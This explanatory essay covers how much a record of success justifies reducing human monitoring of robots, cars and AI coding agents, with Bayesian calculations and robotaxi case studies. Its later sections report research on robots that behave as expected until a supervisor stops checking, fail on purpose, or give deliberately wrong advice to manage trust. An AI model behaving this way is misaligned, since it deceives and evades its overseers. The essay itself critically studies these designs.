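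The phone distracted her throughout the drive, so her attention didn't simply wear down over time. The NTSB ruled out a lack of experience or knowledge of the system as a factor. She may well have learned on earlier, uneventful trips that the car usually managed without her. But one crash can't show how her attention changed from trip to trip, and some people look at their phones even when they are driving themselves.

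Moray and Inagaki's standard for complacency is easy to apply here. The system was experimental, Uber had reason to expect it to fail, and a failure could kill someone within seconds. No sensible policy would have allowed the operator to look at her phone for long periods.

The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing the risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Uber had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, which made the operator's attention even more important. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each test car from two to one. A second operator might have seen the pedestrian, or noticed that the first one wasn't watching the road.

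Uber also had a camera inside the car that filmed the operator, and investigators later used the video to establish where she had been looking. Regular checks of such recordings could have revealed a habit of looking at the phone before it contributed to a death.

### Software agents

People who supervise software agents also appear to check individual actions less as they gain experience. Anthropic, an AI company, studied users of Claude Code, its program that writes and runs computer code for them. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without approving each step about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with 750 or more. Their interruption rate also rose, from 5% to about 9%. This doesn't necessarily mean they monitored the program more closely, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, while someone who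 lets the program run has to interrupt it. In the study, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic describes the shift as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that the program asks for approval by default, so some users may just have changed the settings to suit themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the program from the start. Requiring approval at every step doesn't guarantee careful checking either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests and suggests that manual review can become a habit, though the approval rate would also be high if nearly all the requests were safe.

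## How much a record of success justifies less monitoring

Studies of drivers and operators show how much people monitor a machine, but not how much they should. Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, so judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking is sensible. A supervisor can work out that standard from how likely the robot is to fail, what the supervisor gives up to check it, and how much harm a check would prevent. For now, this section assumes that the robot behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching.

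### When a look pays for itself

Let p be the probability that the robot fails on the next run, L the loss that a look would avert if it did, and c the monitoring cost. On average a look saves p × L, so it is worthwhile when

p × L > c

By this rule, checking the tray in the linen example from the first section was worthwhile only if more than one run in thirty went wrong. L includes only the harm that a check can still prevent. Someone who sees on camera that the robot is turning towards the wrong lift can prevent most of the loss, while phoning the ward an hour later may prevent very little.

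The supervisor has to estimate p from the robot's record. One common method starts from a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the first run. She then weights each rate by the chance that a robot with that rate would have produced the record. For n checked runs without a failure, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the weighted average of p is 1/(n + 2).

Suppose a look costs 1 and averts a loss of 1,000.

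| Clean checked runs | Expected failure rate | Average loss a look averts | Confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 2 | 500 | 0.1% |
| 98 | 1 in 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 498 | 1 in 500 | 2 | 39% |
| 998 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 2,994 | 1 in 2,996 | 0.33 | 95% |

Checking every run is no longer worthwhile after about 1,000 runs without a failure, or 50 days of deliveries. At that point, there is still a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. The supervisor needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below that.

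If L includes everything the hospital would regret about an error, the average is a good enough guide. But it is hard to put a figure on the harm of a wrong dose. The stricter standard protects a hospital that has set L too low, because the first rule would also require 3,000 clean runs if the loss were three times as large.

How long checking stays worthwhile also depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives a new robot an even chance of failing on its first run, which is absurdly high for a machine the manufacturer has tested. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on failure rates near 0 and 1, and it lowers the number of clean runs needed before checking can stop from 998 to 499.

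A robot that errs once in 50 runs has almost no chance of completing 998 runs without an error. If an update reduces its error rate to one in 500, it has about a 14% chance. After 998 error-free runs, the supervisor would stop checking, even though the average loss would be 2 per unchecked run and only 1 per check. If she sees one failure along the way, her estimate of the failure rate after n runs becomes 2/(n + 2), and she needs 1,998 runs in all before she can stop.

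### How often to sample

The rule treats each run separately, which suits errors that affect only one run. A worn sensor, however, may spoil every run until someone finds it, so the supervisor has to decide how long she can leave the robot between checks.

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, set out a procedure for deciding how often to monitor. The supervisor resets the controls after each sample, using the best information she has, and wants the sampling interval with the highest payoff. She uses Bayesian preposterior analysis to work out, before sampling, what she might find, what she would do in each case, and whether the average improvement justifies taking the sample.

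A simple case shows how the interval depends on the robot. Suppose a lasting fault appears with probability h on each run, every run with the fault costs ℓ, and a look always finds it. If she looks every N runs, she pays c/N per run for looking. A fault lasts about N/2 runs before she finds it, which costs about h × ℓ × N/2 per run. The total is lowest when

N = √(2c / (h × ℓ))

With c = 1, h = 1 in 1,000 and ℓ = 20, she should look every tenth run. If the robot becomes a quarter as likely to develop a fault, she should look every twentieth run. The number of looks falls only by half because she also has to consider how long a fault would last.

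People don't seem to instinctively choose the best interval. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly varying signal and paid for each sample. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

### What a look is worth as information

Checking a run can be worthwhile even if it costs more than the average loss it prevents on that run, because the result can change what the supervisor does afterwards. Suppose she has seen 998 clean runs, expects 5,000 more runs, and would never hear about errors on runs she doesn't check. One more check costs 1 and prevents an average loss of 1, so under the simple rule she might as well stop.

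But the look has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a failure. If it does, her expected failure rate doubles to about 2 in 1,000, and checking the remaining 5,000 runs then saves about 1 per run more than it costs, or about 5,000 in total. A 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 5,000 is worth 5. The look is therefore worth about 6 in total, mostly because of what she might learn. By the same arithmetic, if 5,000 runs remain, another look is worthwhile until she has seen about 1,740 clean runs.

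The value of this information depends on how long the supervisor will use it. On the robot's last day before the hospital replaces it, a check is worth only the loss it prevents on that run. Early in the robot's working life, she should check more often than she would under the simple rule.

### Quiet runs that nobody checked

Once the supervisor stops checking every run, most of her evidence is runs that nobody complained about. The strength of this evidence depends on d, the probability that she learns of an unchecked failure anyway, for instance because the ward calls.

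A robot with failure rate p completes a checked run cleanly with probability 1 − p. An unchecked run stays quiet with probability 1 − d × p, because only some failures lead to a complaint. When p is small, 1 − d × p is almost the same as (1 − p)ᵈ. One quiet unchecked run therefore changes her estimate about as much as a fraction d of a clean checked run. After n clean checked runs and m quiet unchecked ones, the expected failure rate is roughly

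1/(n + d × m + 2)

If ward staff report three in ten of a robot's errors, 1,000 unchecked runs with no reported errors provide as much evidence of reliability as 300 checked runs with no errors. A supervisor who checked none of the 1,000 runs but counted them all as successes would put the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000, when the evidence supports only about 1 in 300. If staff never reported errors, the lack of reports would give her no evidence about the failure rate.

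Less checking also makes the record grow more slowly. Suppose a user checks a random tenth of the runs and later discovers one in ten of the errors in the unchecked runs. Each run then provides, on average, 0.19 times as much evidence as a checked run, so evidence that would take 50 days to collect under full checking takes about 260.

The value of d also depends on the kind of error. If nurses report 90% of missing trays but only 5% of wrong doses, a thousand runs without a report count as evidence equal to 900 checked runs for missing trays, but only 50 for wrong doses.

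A log may show that a car's safety software failed without showing whether it raised a false alarm or missed a hazard. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) find that such coarse data can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to use it cautiously.

Interventions leave gaps in the record too. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes doesn't prove that it needed to brake. If the supervisor stops the robot outside a lift that looks wrong, she may prevent an error, but she won't find out whether the robot was about to make one. To count the run properly, someone has to work out what would have happened if she hadn't stopped it.

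### Failures too rare to wait for

The more harm a failure would do, the longer the record of success a supervisor needs before monitoring less. If the harm from an error is ten million times the burden of checking a run, the simple rule requires about ten million runs without an error, which would take one robot nearly 1,400 years at twenty runs a day.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, make the same point about flight software. They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, a tester would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

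They also consider whether testers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they remove bugs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

It is similarly difficult to show that autonomous cars are safe. About one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) conclude that developers would have to drive autonomous cars for millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the human fatality rate. A fleet of 100 cars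 driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles and the supervisor's 3,000 runs both come from the rule of thumb that you need about 3/p trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p.

### Starting with some confidence

These calculations give little or no weight to what the supervisor knew before the first run. A manufacturer's tests, a simple emergency brake or experience with similar robots may justify some confidence, but they rarely provide enough information to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Researchers at City, University of London and elsewhere have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the record.

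Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to autonomous cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% of her belief falls on a car only slightly worse than human drivers, since a much worse car would soon give itself away. If θ is her initial confidence and p is the human fatality rate, her confidence after n miles without a death is roughly

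θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−p × n))

An assessor whose prior confidence θ is 90% needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. If θ is 10%, she needs 476 million, compared with 275 million in the RAND calculation. The case for the car therefore depends heavily on prior confidence. A single death also greatly increases the number of miles needed. For a target about two and a half times stricter than the human rate, Zhao and colleagues find that an assessor who starts at 90% needs 3.9 billion miles if one person has died.

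The approach is more practical for less dangerous machines. If the hospital supervisor starts out 90% confident that her robot errs less than once in 10,000 runs, she needs about 830 checked runs without an error to be 95% confident that it errs less than once in 1,000. If she starts out only 10% confident, she needs about 5,700.

Assessors can easily claim 90% confidence without enough evidence to justify it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that safety assessments made before operation can be badly wrong. Strigini (2025) shows in workshop slides that a modest doubt can dominate the estimated failure rate. If an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails once in ten million missions, but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in a hundred, the average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000.

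Close monitoring at the start can quickly remove that kind of doubt. A system that fails once in a hundred missions has less than a 1% chance of completing 500 without a failure. After 500 clean missions, the average failure rate in Strigini's example falls to about 7 in a million. But 500 clean missions barely reduce a suspicion that the system fails once in 10,000, because such a system would still have a 95% chance of completing them without a failure.

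### Confidence for the next few months

A hospital may only need to know that it can run its robot safely until the next review, not for decades. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead a clean record supports continued use.

If an assessor is 90% confident that a system has no dangerous design faults, any period of operation without failure makes her about 94% confident that it will run without failure for a further period five times as long. For example, after two months without failure, she can be about 94% confident in the next ten. The calculation allows for the most worrying possibility, that the system is good enough to have survived so far but bad enough to fail soon.

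The five-to-one ratio applies to the amount of use, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, one clean year justifies confidence in only about another year and a half. In one example, a company runs five vehicles for two years, then starts production and adds ten a month. The period it can be confident about drops to 10 months when production starts. If it adds three a month for the first year before moving to ten, the period drops only to about 15 months.

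Bishop and colleagues think this method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as a crane in a factory, or the early use of more complicated machines. Hardly anyone can be 90% confident that the machine-learning software in an ordinary self-driving car has no dangerous faults. The calculation also assumes that there are no mishaps, and a single one removes the confidence it provides.

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, likewise argue that deploying a car before its safety is certain may be acceptable if feedback afterwards quickly reduces the uncertainty. This is a reason to keep monitoring after deployment, since an operator who stops monitoring loses much of the feedback that made the risk acceptable.

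### Why an old record loses value

A record of success shows how a particular robot performed in a particular place. If the manufacturer updates the software or a hospital sends the robot to another ward, the supervisor has to decide how much of the record still applies.

Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that a new version or city is no more dangerous, she needs no more miles. If she is 99% confident, she needs another 19 million, and if she is 80% confident, another 170 million.

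The last figure is odd, because the original car needed only 69 million miles from scratch. The assessor started with 90% confidence that the original was a hundred times safer than human drivers. In this calculation, her only starting belief about the new version is that it is probably no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the result with a fresh assessment rather than discarding the old evidence.

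In this calculation, too long a record can even lower confidence in the new car. A huge number of clean miles suggests that the old car was exceptionally safe, perhaps safer than the new one could be, so the assessor's small initial doubt about the new version carries more weight. This happens partly because the calculation assumes the worst case, but an updated robot may indeed be less safe than a predecessor with an outstanding record.

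In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Even so, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide only as much evidence about summer safety as about 120 such summer scenarios.

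That exchange rate is specific to their example, but it shows what a hospital might face. If the supervisor's 998 clean runs were worth only 120 after an update, the failure rate she expects would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 122. A check that costs 1 would again avert an average loss of about 8, and checking every run would be worthwhile for roughly the next 880 runs. If the robot had moved to a busier ward, and she had no reason to expect the job there to be easier, the old record might be worth even less.

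The supervisor's skill can also change. If she gets less practice at spotting errors and now catches 70% instead of 93%, each check prevents less harm. Under the simple rule, she would then check less often, even though the patients are less safe. It would usually make more sense to restore her skill than to accept the lower value of her checks. Her fading skill also weakens the record, because a run she checked and judged fine counts as only about 0.7 of a fully checked run.

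Finally, a supervised robot's record reflects the supervisor's work as well as the robot's. If the supervisor corrected the robot before it did any harm, a year without injuries doesn't show how it would have performed alone. Developers of self-driving cars partly address this by counting how often test drivers take over. Zhao and colleagues consider a falling trend in takeovers useful for planning, but argue against basing safety claims on it. The rate could fall because the car has improved, or because drivers trust it more and step in less.

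### Taking the driver out of a robotaxi

Robotaxi companies must decide when a record justifies removing the person in the driver's seat. Nuro, which develops self-driving systems, began testing Lucid Gravity cars around the clock in the San Francisco Bay Area and Houston in December 2025, always with a safety operator on board. *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nuro then ran cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas to test encounters with pedestrians and with drivers who ignored right of way. It also used large-scale simulation. In May 2026, California gave Nuro a permit for driverless testing, and in November the companies announced that they had started it on public roads.

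Uber employees are to ride next, and the companies plan to admit the public in early 2027. These stages limit who is exposed to an unexpected fault, and the closed course let Nuro observe the car with nobody ready to correct it. But knowing what kinds of tests a car has been through can't replace a failure rate. The test record could also soon become inadequate as the fleet grows. De Boer reports in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Hit Bay Area Roads Without a Safety Driver* that Uber has committed to buying at least 35,000 of the cars. On Bishop and colleagues' reasoning, a few failure-free months with a small test fleet would justify confidence in only a short period of operation by a fleet of that size.

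In early 2026, Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its robotaxis in Austin, but it seems to have moved some of its supervision to other cars instead of ending it. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* describes claims that the monitors were following in other cars, though nobody had officially confirmed what those cars were for. A person in a following car can still see some errors, but has less chance of preventing them.

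Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, relies on its cars to request help instead of having remote agents passively watch them for trouble. According to Business Day's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that about 70 agents are on duty at any time. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, usually gets advice within seconds, and can reject the advice. Tangermann, in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, puts the fleet at several thousand cars, which means dozens of cars for each agent on duty.

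This arrangement saves a lot of attention, but it works only if the car detects when it is having difficulty. A car that misreads a scene without detecting any ambiguity doesn't request help. A trip without requests is therefore weak evidence that the car made no such errors, unless Waymo also reviews recordings or learns of errors from a passenger, another driver or a crash.

Regulators can also limit the harm a mistaken decision could do. In July 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cleared Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, subject to state and local approval. The Associated Press's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Zoox may deploy at most 2,500 of them over two years while it works to prove they are safe. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had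 offered promises without data, according to KIRO 7's longer version of the report.

The cap limits the risk, but two years may be too short to show whether the cars are as safe as human drivers. If all 2,500 cars started at once and each drove 40,000 miles a year, they would cover 200 million miles in that time. If no one died, that would give about 89% confidence, based on mileage alone, that the cars were at least as safe as human drivers. This calculation requires mileage data, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety says most companies don't report for their autonomous cars, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate.

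## Robots that plan around their supervisor's trust

A robot's record is easiest to interpret if its behaviour doesn't depend on what its supervisor thinks of it. Some researchers have built robots that estimate how much a person trusts them and use the estimate to decide what to do next. Such a robot can affect how closely its supervisor watches it. It may do its easiest jobs first so that people stop interrupting it, or take the route its supervisor expects until she checks less often.

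### Clearing a table

Min Chen and colleagues describe one of these robots in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the person's trust, so they call the model a trust-POMDP.

In their task, a robot arm clears three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, the person can either let it continue or intervene by moving the object herself. The team earns points for each object.

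| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot assigns a probability to each of seven trust levels, then repeats these steps.

1. It predicts how likely the person is to intervene on each remaining object.
2. It chooses the object that promises the most points over the whole task, allowing for how the attempt may change her trust and what her reaction may reveal about it.
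3. It observes whether she intervenes and whether the attempt succeeds, and updates the probabilities.

The model's predictions depend on how many points she can expect if she lets the robot continue. If she thinks it has a 90% chance of moving the glass safely, she expects to gain 1.8 points, and the model predicts that she will let it try 86% of the time. If she thinks the chance is 50%, she expects to lose 3 points, and the model predicts that she will let it try only 5% of the time. She loses no points if the robot fails to move a bottle, so even a wary person will usually let it try.

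Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people online, then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust and reached for the most valuable objects first. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles and left the glass until last. It earned more points than the other robot, both with 201 people who watched videos online and with 20 who worked beside a real robot arm. Online, people intervened 54% less often when it reached for the can and 31% less often when it reached for the glass. Beside the real arm, nobody intervened for the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass.

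The robot always succeeded in these experiments, so every intervention wasted points. The results show that the method can reduce unnecessary interventions, but not that it preserves useful ones. They also don't show that the robot needed to estimate anyone's trust. A simple rule of starting with the least risky objects would probably have led to much the same order, but the experiments didn't include one. A model of people's choices that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that left it out, despite having more parameters.

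### When more trust makes the team do worse

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that fails with the glass 90% of the time. If the person lets it try, the team loses 7.8 points on average, so she should intervene. The robot now reaches for the glass first, while her trust is still low and she is most likely to stop it.

In another version of the simulation, the robot could also fail on purpose, and the reward for a bottle was cut to 0.3 points. The robot begins with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If she intervenes, her trust is already low, and the robot moves on to the glass. If she lets it continue, it deliberately fails with the bottles so that she trusts it less and stops it when it reaches for the glass.

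A robot programmed to maximize the person's trust also starts with the glass, but does so to protect that trust. She is most likely to intervene at the start, which would keep her from seeing the robot fail. If she lets it try, an early failure reduces her trust less than a later one would. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the robot that maximized the team's points. More trust can make a team do worse because it makes people less likely to intervene when they should.

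The deliberate failures happened only in simulation, so nobody knows whether real people would respond as the model predicts. The researchers chose failure as a signal because their robot arm couldn't speak. But a robot that can estimate a 90% chance of breaking a glass could turn on a warning light or leave the glass for the person. The person would learn more from either than from a dropped bottle, and wouldn't conclude that the robot is bad at moving bottles.

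### Expected routes first, cheaper routes later

Zahedi and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to supervision in *Trust-Aware Planning*. Their robot has information about the task that its supervisor lacks. It can follow an explicable plan, which matches what she expects, or a more efficient plan that would surprise her. If she watches it follow the more efficient plan, she may think it has made a mistake and stop it.

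Suppose a delivery robot can take a service corridor that its supervisor believes is closed. The main corridor takes 12 minutes and the service corridor takes 8. If she sees the robot heading for the service corridor, she stops it, and the delivery takes 20 minutes.

The model divides trust into levels, and the supervisor's check probability falls as her trust rises. An explicable plan always raises her trust by one level, unless it is already at the highest. After the cheaper plan:

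- if she didn't check, her trust rises one level, because the robot reached its goal;
- if she checked, her trust either stays the same or falls one level, and it is more likely to fall the more the plan differs from what she expected.

In their tests, Zahedi and colleagues assume that trust always falls when the supervisor sees the cheaper plan. One test has four trust levels, with values of 0, 0.26, 0.51 and 0.76, and the supervisor checks with a probability of 1 minus trust. This gives the following results for the delivery robot at two of the levels.

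| | Trust 0.26 | Trust 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she checks and trust falls | 74% | 24% |
| Chance that she doesn't check | 26%, and trust rises | 76%, and trust stays at the highest level |
| Average cost of the service corridor | 16.9 minutes | 10.9 minutes |
| Cost of the main corridor | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |

At low trust, the service corridor takes longer on average and usually lowers trust further. At the highest trust level, it saves about a minute per run and usually leaves trust unchanged. The usual solution is therefore to follow explicable plans until trust is high and then switch to faster ones. If the robot considers only the current run, switching is worthwhile once the probability of a check drops below one in three. This threshold resembles a trust boundary, the lowest level of monitoring at which a self-interested robot still prefers the safe plan.

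If the robot uses the service corridor only when her trust is at its highest level, she catches it there about once in four runs. Her trust then drops a level, and one run through the main corridor restores it. The robot therefore spends about 81% of its runs at the highest level. This recovery looks too quick, since one failure in the memory experiment by Yang and colleagues undid the trust gained from about three successes. If her trust took three runs to recover, the robot would spend about 58% of its runs at the highest level, and this plan would still save time, but less.

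### The rover and the supervisors

Zahedi and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rover can carry several samples at once, but the astronaut supervising it thinks it must empty its store before collecting another. The resulting policy followed explicable plans at the three lower trust levels and the less costly plan at the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected value of −179, compared with −416 for always following explicable plans. These values are negative costs, so the policy cut the expected cost by 57%.

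The two policies differ only once trust reaches the highest level, so the whole saving comes from that level. Because the model gives the rover a different task at each level, the size of the saving depends heavily on how much the more efficient plan saves on the highest level's task.

The researchers then recruited 79 people, mostly students, to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. The robot moved around to do tasks such as fetching coffee, using a map that differed from the one participants saw. In each round, a participant chose between watching the robot and labelling images for extra points.

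| | Robot would reach the goal | Robot would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Label images | 200 | −100 |
| Watch and let it finish | 100 | −200 |
| Watch and stop it | 50 | 50 |

After each round, participants rated their trust, and their ratings determined which of four tasks the robot did next. In the trust-aware condition, the robot followed the explicable plan at the two lower trust levels and the optimal plan at the two higher ones. Other groups had a robot that always chose the explicable plan, always chose the optimal plan, or picked between the two at random.

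| Condition | Recruited | Trust after the last round, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 0.74 |
| Random | 20 | 0.55 |
| Always optimal | 17 | 0.39 |
| Always explicable | 18 | not reported |

The evidence that the trust-aware robot earned more trust than the always-optimal one is fairly strong (p = 0.0008). The evidence that it earned more trust than the random robot is weaker. That p-value of 0.032 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.06.

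Trust rose in both the trust-aware and the always-explicable groups. The standardised rise was nearly twice as large in the always-explicable group (1.59 against 0.84), but the difference between the rises was not significant. The researchers suggest that the trust-aware robot builds trust about as well as the always-explicable one, but the samples were too small to show this.

### People who stopped watching

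The researchers excluded everyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of its behaviour. This makes sense for studying how people react to surprising plans. But the method is meant to build enough trust that supervisors can stop watching, so the excluded people showed the behaviour it was supposed to produce.

Their strategy was also sensible, because with these payoffs labelling images earns more on average unless the robot fails more than 40% of the time. Both of the robot's plans reached the goal on its own map, which the study treats as correct, so a participant who labelled images in all ten rounds would have earned the most points. The researchers would have removed her from the results.

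Zahedi and colleagues don't report how many people remained, but their test statistics imply 52 of the 79. That means they dropped 9 of the 20 people in the random condition and 8 of the 18 in the always-explicable one, but 6 of the 24 in the trust-aware condition and 4 of the 17 in the always-optimal one. According to their model, unwatched runs raise trust, so the people they dropped probably trusted the robot more than those who stayed. Dropping a larger share of the random group may therefore have exaggerated the trust-aware robot's advantage over the random one.

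The experiment also produced some of the more relevant evidence on trust and monitoring, because participants had to give up paid work to watch. The researchers used the other three groups' choices to estimate the probability of checking at each trust level, from lowest to highest: 0.72, 0.64, 0.52 and 0.23. The last three are close to 1 minus trust in the rover example. People at the lowest level checked less than that rule predicts, skipping more than a quarter of their chances to watch. These figures can't isolate the effect of trust, because people at different trust levels also saw different tasks.

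### Where the savings came from

The average total cost was 156 in the trust-aware group and 3,170 in the always-explicable group. This total adds the cost of the robot's plans to the minutes people spent watching, at about three minutes a round.

The reported t value of 9.63 doesn't follow from the reported averages and standard deviations, which give about 3.2 for groups of 18 and 10. The error is probably in the standard deviation of 4,045 for the always-explicable group. Ten rounds could cost at most about 5,030, so the costs can't have varied that much. Dividing the standard deviation by 3, the square root of one less than the group's size, and recalculating gives exactly the reported t value, so the researchers probably left out this division. The difference in cost is statistically significant with either t value.

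A more serious limitation is that nearly all the savings came from one task.

| Task | Explicable plan | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 17 | 8 |
| 4 | 500 | 19 |

Without the fourth task, ten explicable rounds could have cost at most 170, plus 30 for watching. The always-explicable group's average of 3,170 means that its members saw the fourth task about six times each. The experiment shows that meeting a supervisor's expectations can greatly increase costs when she is badly wrong about the situation, but it doesn't show that a trust-aware robot would typically cut costs twentyfold.

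When the supervisor is that wrong, correcting her would often be better. The model allows the robot to explain its plan for some penalty, but in the experiment the robot could only choose between two routes. Telling her that the expected route is blocked would probably carry a far smaller penalty than the 481 points the robot accepted to avoid surprising her.

### If the robot is wrong

Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot understands the task correctly. They say this makes it acceptable for the robot to work towards complete trust, since nothing terrible can happen when the supervisor stops watching. If the robot could be wrong, they suggest adding a small chance of a heavily penalized failure on unwatched runs.

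Even a small risk can change which route is better. Suppose the service corridor adds a 1 in 500 risk of losing a tray when nobody is watching, and a lost tray is as bad as a 1,000-minute delay. At the highest trust level, the average for the service corridor, with this risk included, rises from 10.9 to 12.4 minutes, and the main corridor becomes the better choice again. The robot can make this calculation only if its designers have a reasonable estimate of the risk.

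The method can also make the supervisor's evidence misleading. If the robot uses the main corridor while she is watching closely, her record of clean runs comes from the main corridor. A thousand of those runs are little evidence that the service corridor is safe, but because of them she has stopped checking by the time the robot begins to use it.

### A bonus for earning trust

A robot that plans only for task performance may give bad advice on purpose. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scans 15 sites in turn for threats and advises a person whether to put on heavy protective gear before entering each one. They compared two assumptions about what the person does when she distrusts the advice. She either ignores it and decides for herself (the disuse assumption) or does the opposite of what the robot advises (the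 reverse-psychology assumption).

If the robot assumes reverse psychology and the supervisor's trust is low, it recommends the wrong choice so that she will make the right one. The bad advice lowers her trust further, which makes her reaction more predictable. The robot never does this under the disuse assumption, because bad advice then gains it nothing.

The manipulation therefore depends on whether people really do the opposite of what a distrusted robot suggests. Guo and colleagues cite evidence for reverse psychology, but it comes from interactions between people. In simulations that started with low trust, the team did worse when the robot made this assumption wrongly. It scored −809 when the robot wrongly expected its supervisor to do the opposite, compared with −711 when the robot correctly expected to be ignored.

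As a remedy, they gave the robot a bonus for gaining trust, larger at the early sites than at the later ones. When trust started low and the person did use reverse psychology, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but lowered the team's score from −768 to −833. When trust started high, the bonus barely lowered the score.

It was still unclear how large such a bonus should be. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, designed one that limits how much task performance the robot will give up. They assign a value Φ, called a potential, to each level of trust. If one round changes the potential from Φ to Φ′, the robot receives

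bonus = γΦ′ − Φ

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count slightly less.

Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is 100 times trust. A rise in trust from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 20 points, and a fall back to 0.5 subtracts 20. The robot can't gain points by repeatedly losing and regaining trust, because its total bonus depends only on where trust starts and ends.

This also limits the loss in task performance. Suppose the best policy for the task alone would leave trust at 0.4, while the policy the robot chooses with the bonus leaves it at 0.7 and so earns 30 more bonus points. The robot would not have chosen the second policy if it scored more than 30 points lower on the task.

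Guo and colleagues tested the method in the same kind of simulated search, again assuming reverse psychology. As they allowed a larger loss in performance, the robot gave honest advice at more levels of trust. No people took part, and the limit on performance loss holds only if the models of trust and behaviour are right. Designers can also use the method to move trust towards a chosen target instead of always raising it, which suits supervision better if they can work out what the target should be.

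### Keeping other drivers guessing

People who learn what a robot will do can take advantage of it. If a delivery robot always gives way, visitors may learn to walk in front of it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, by Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), presents methods for influencing people who adapt in this way, and reports that these methods maintained their influence across more than 25 interactions better than earlier methods did. According to *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), such methods work by making the robot hard to predict, which reduces trust.

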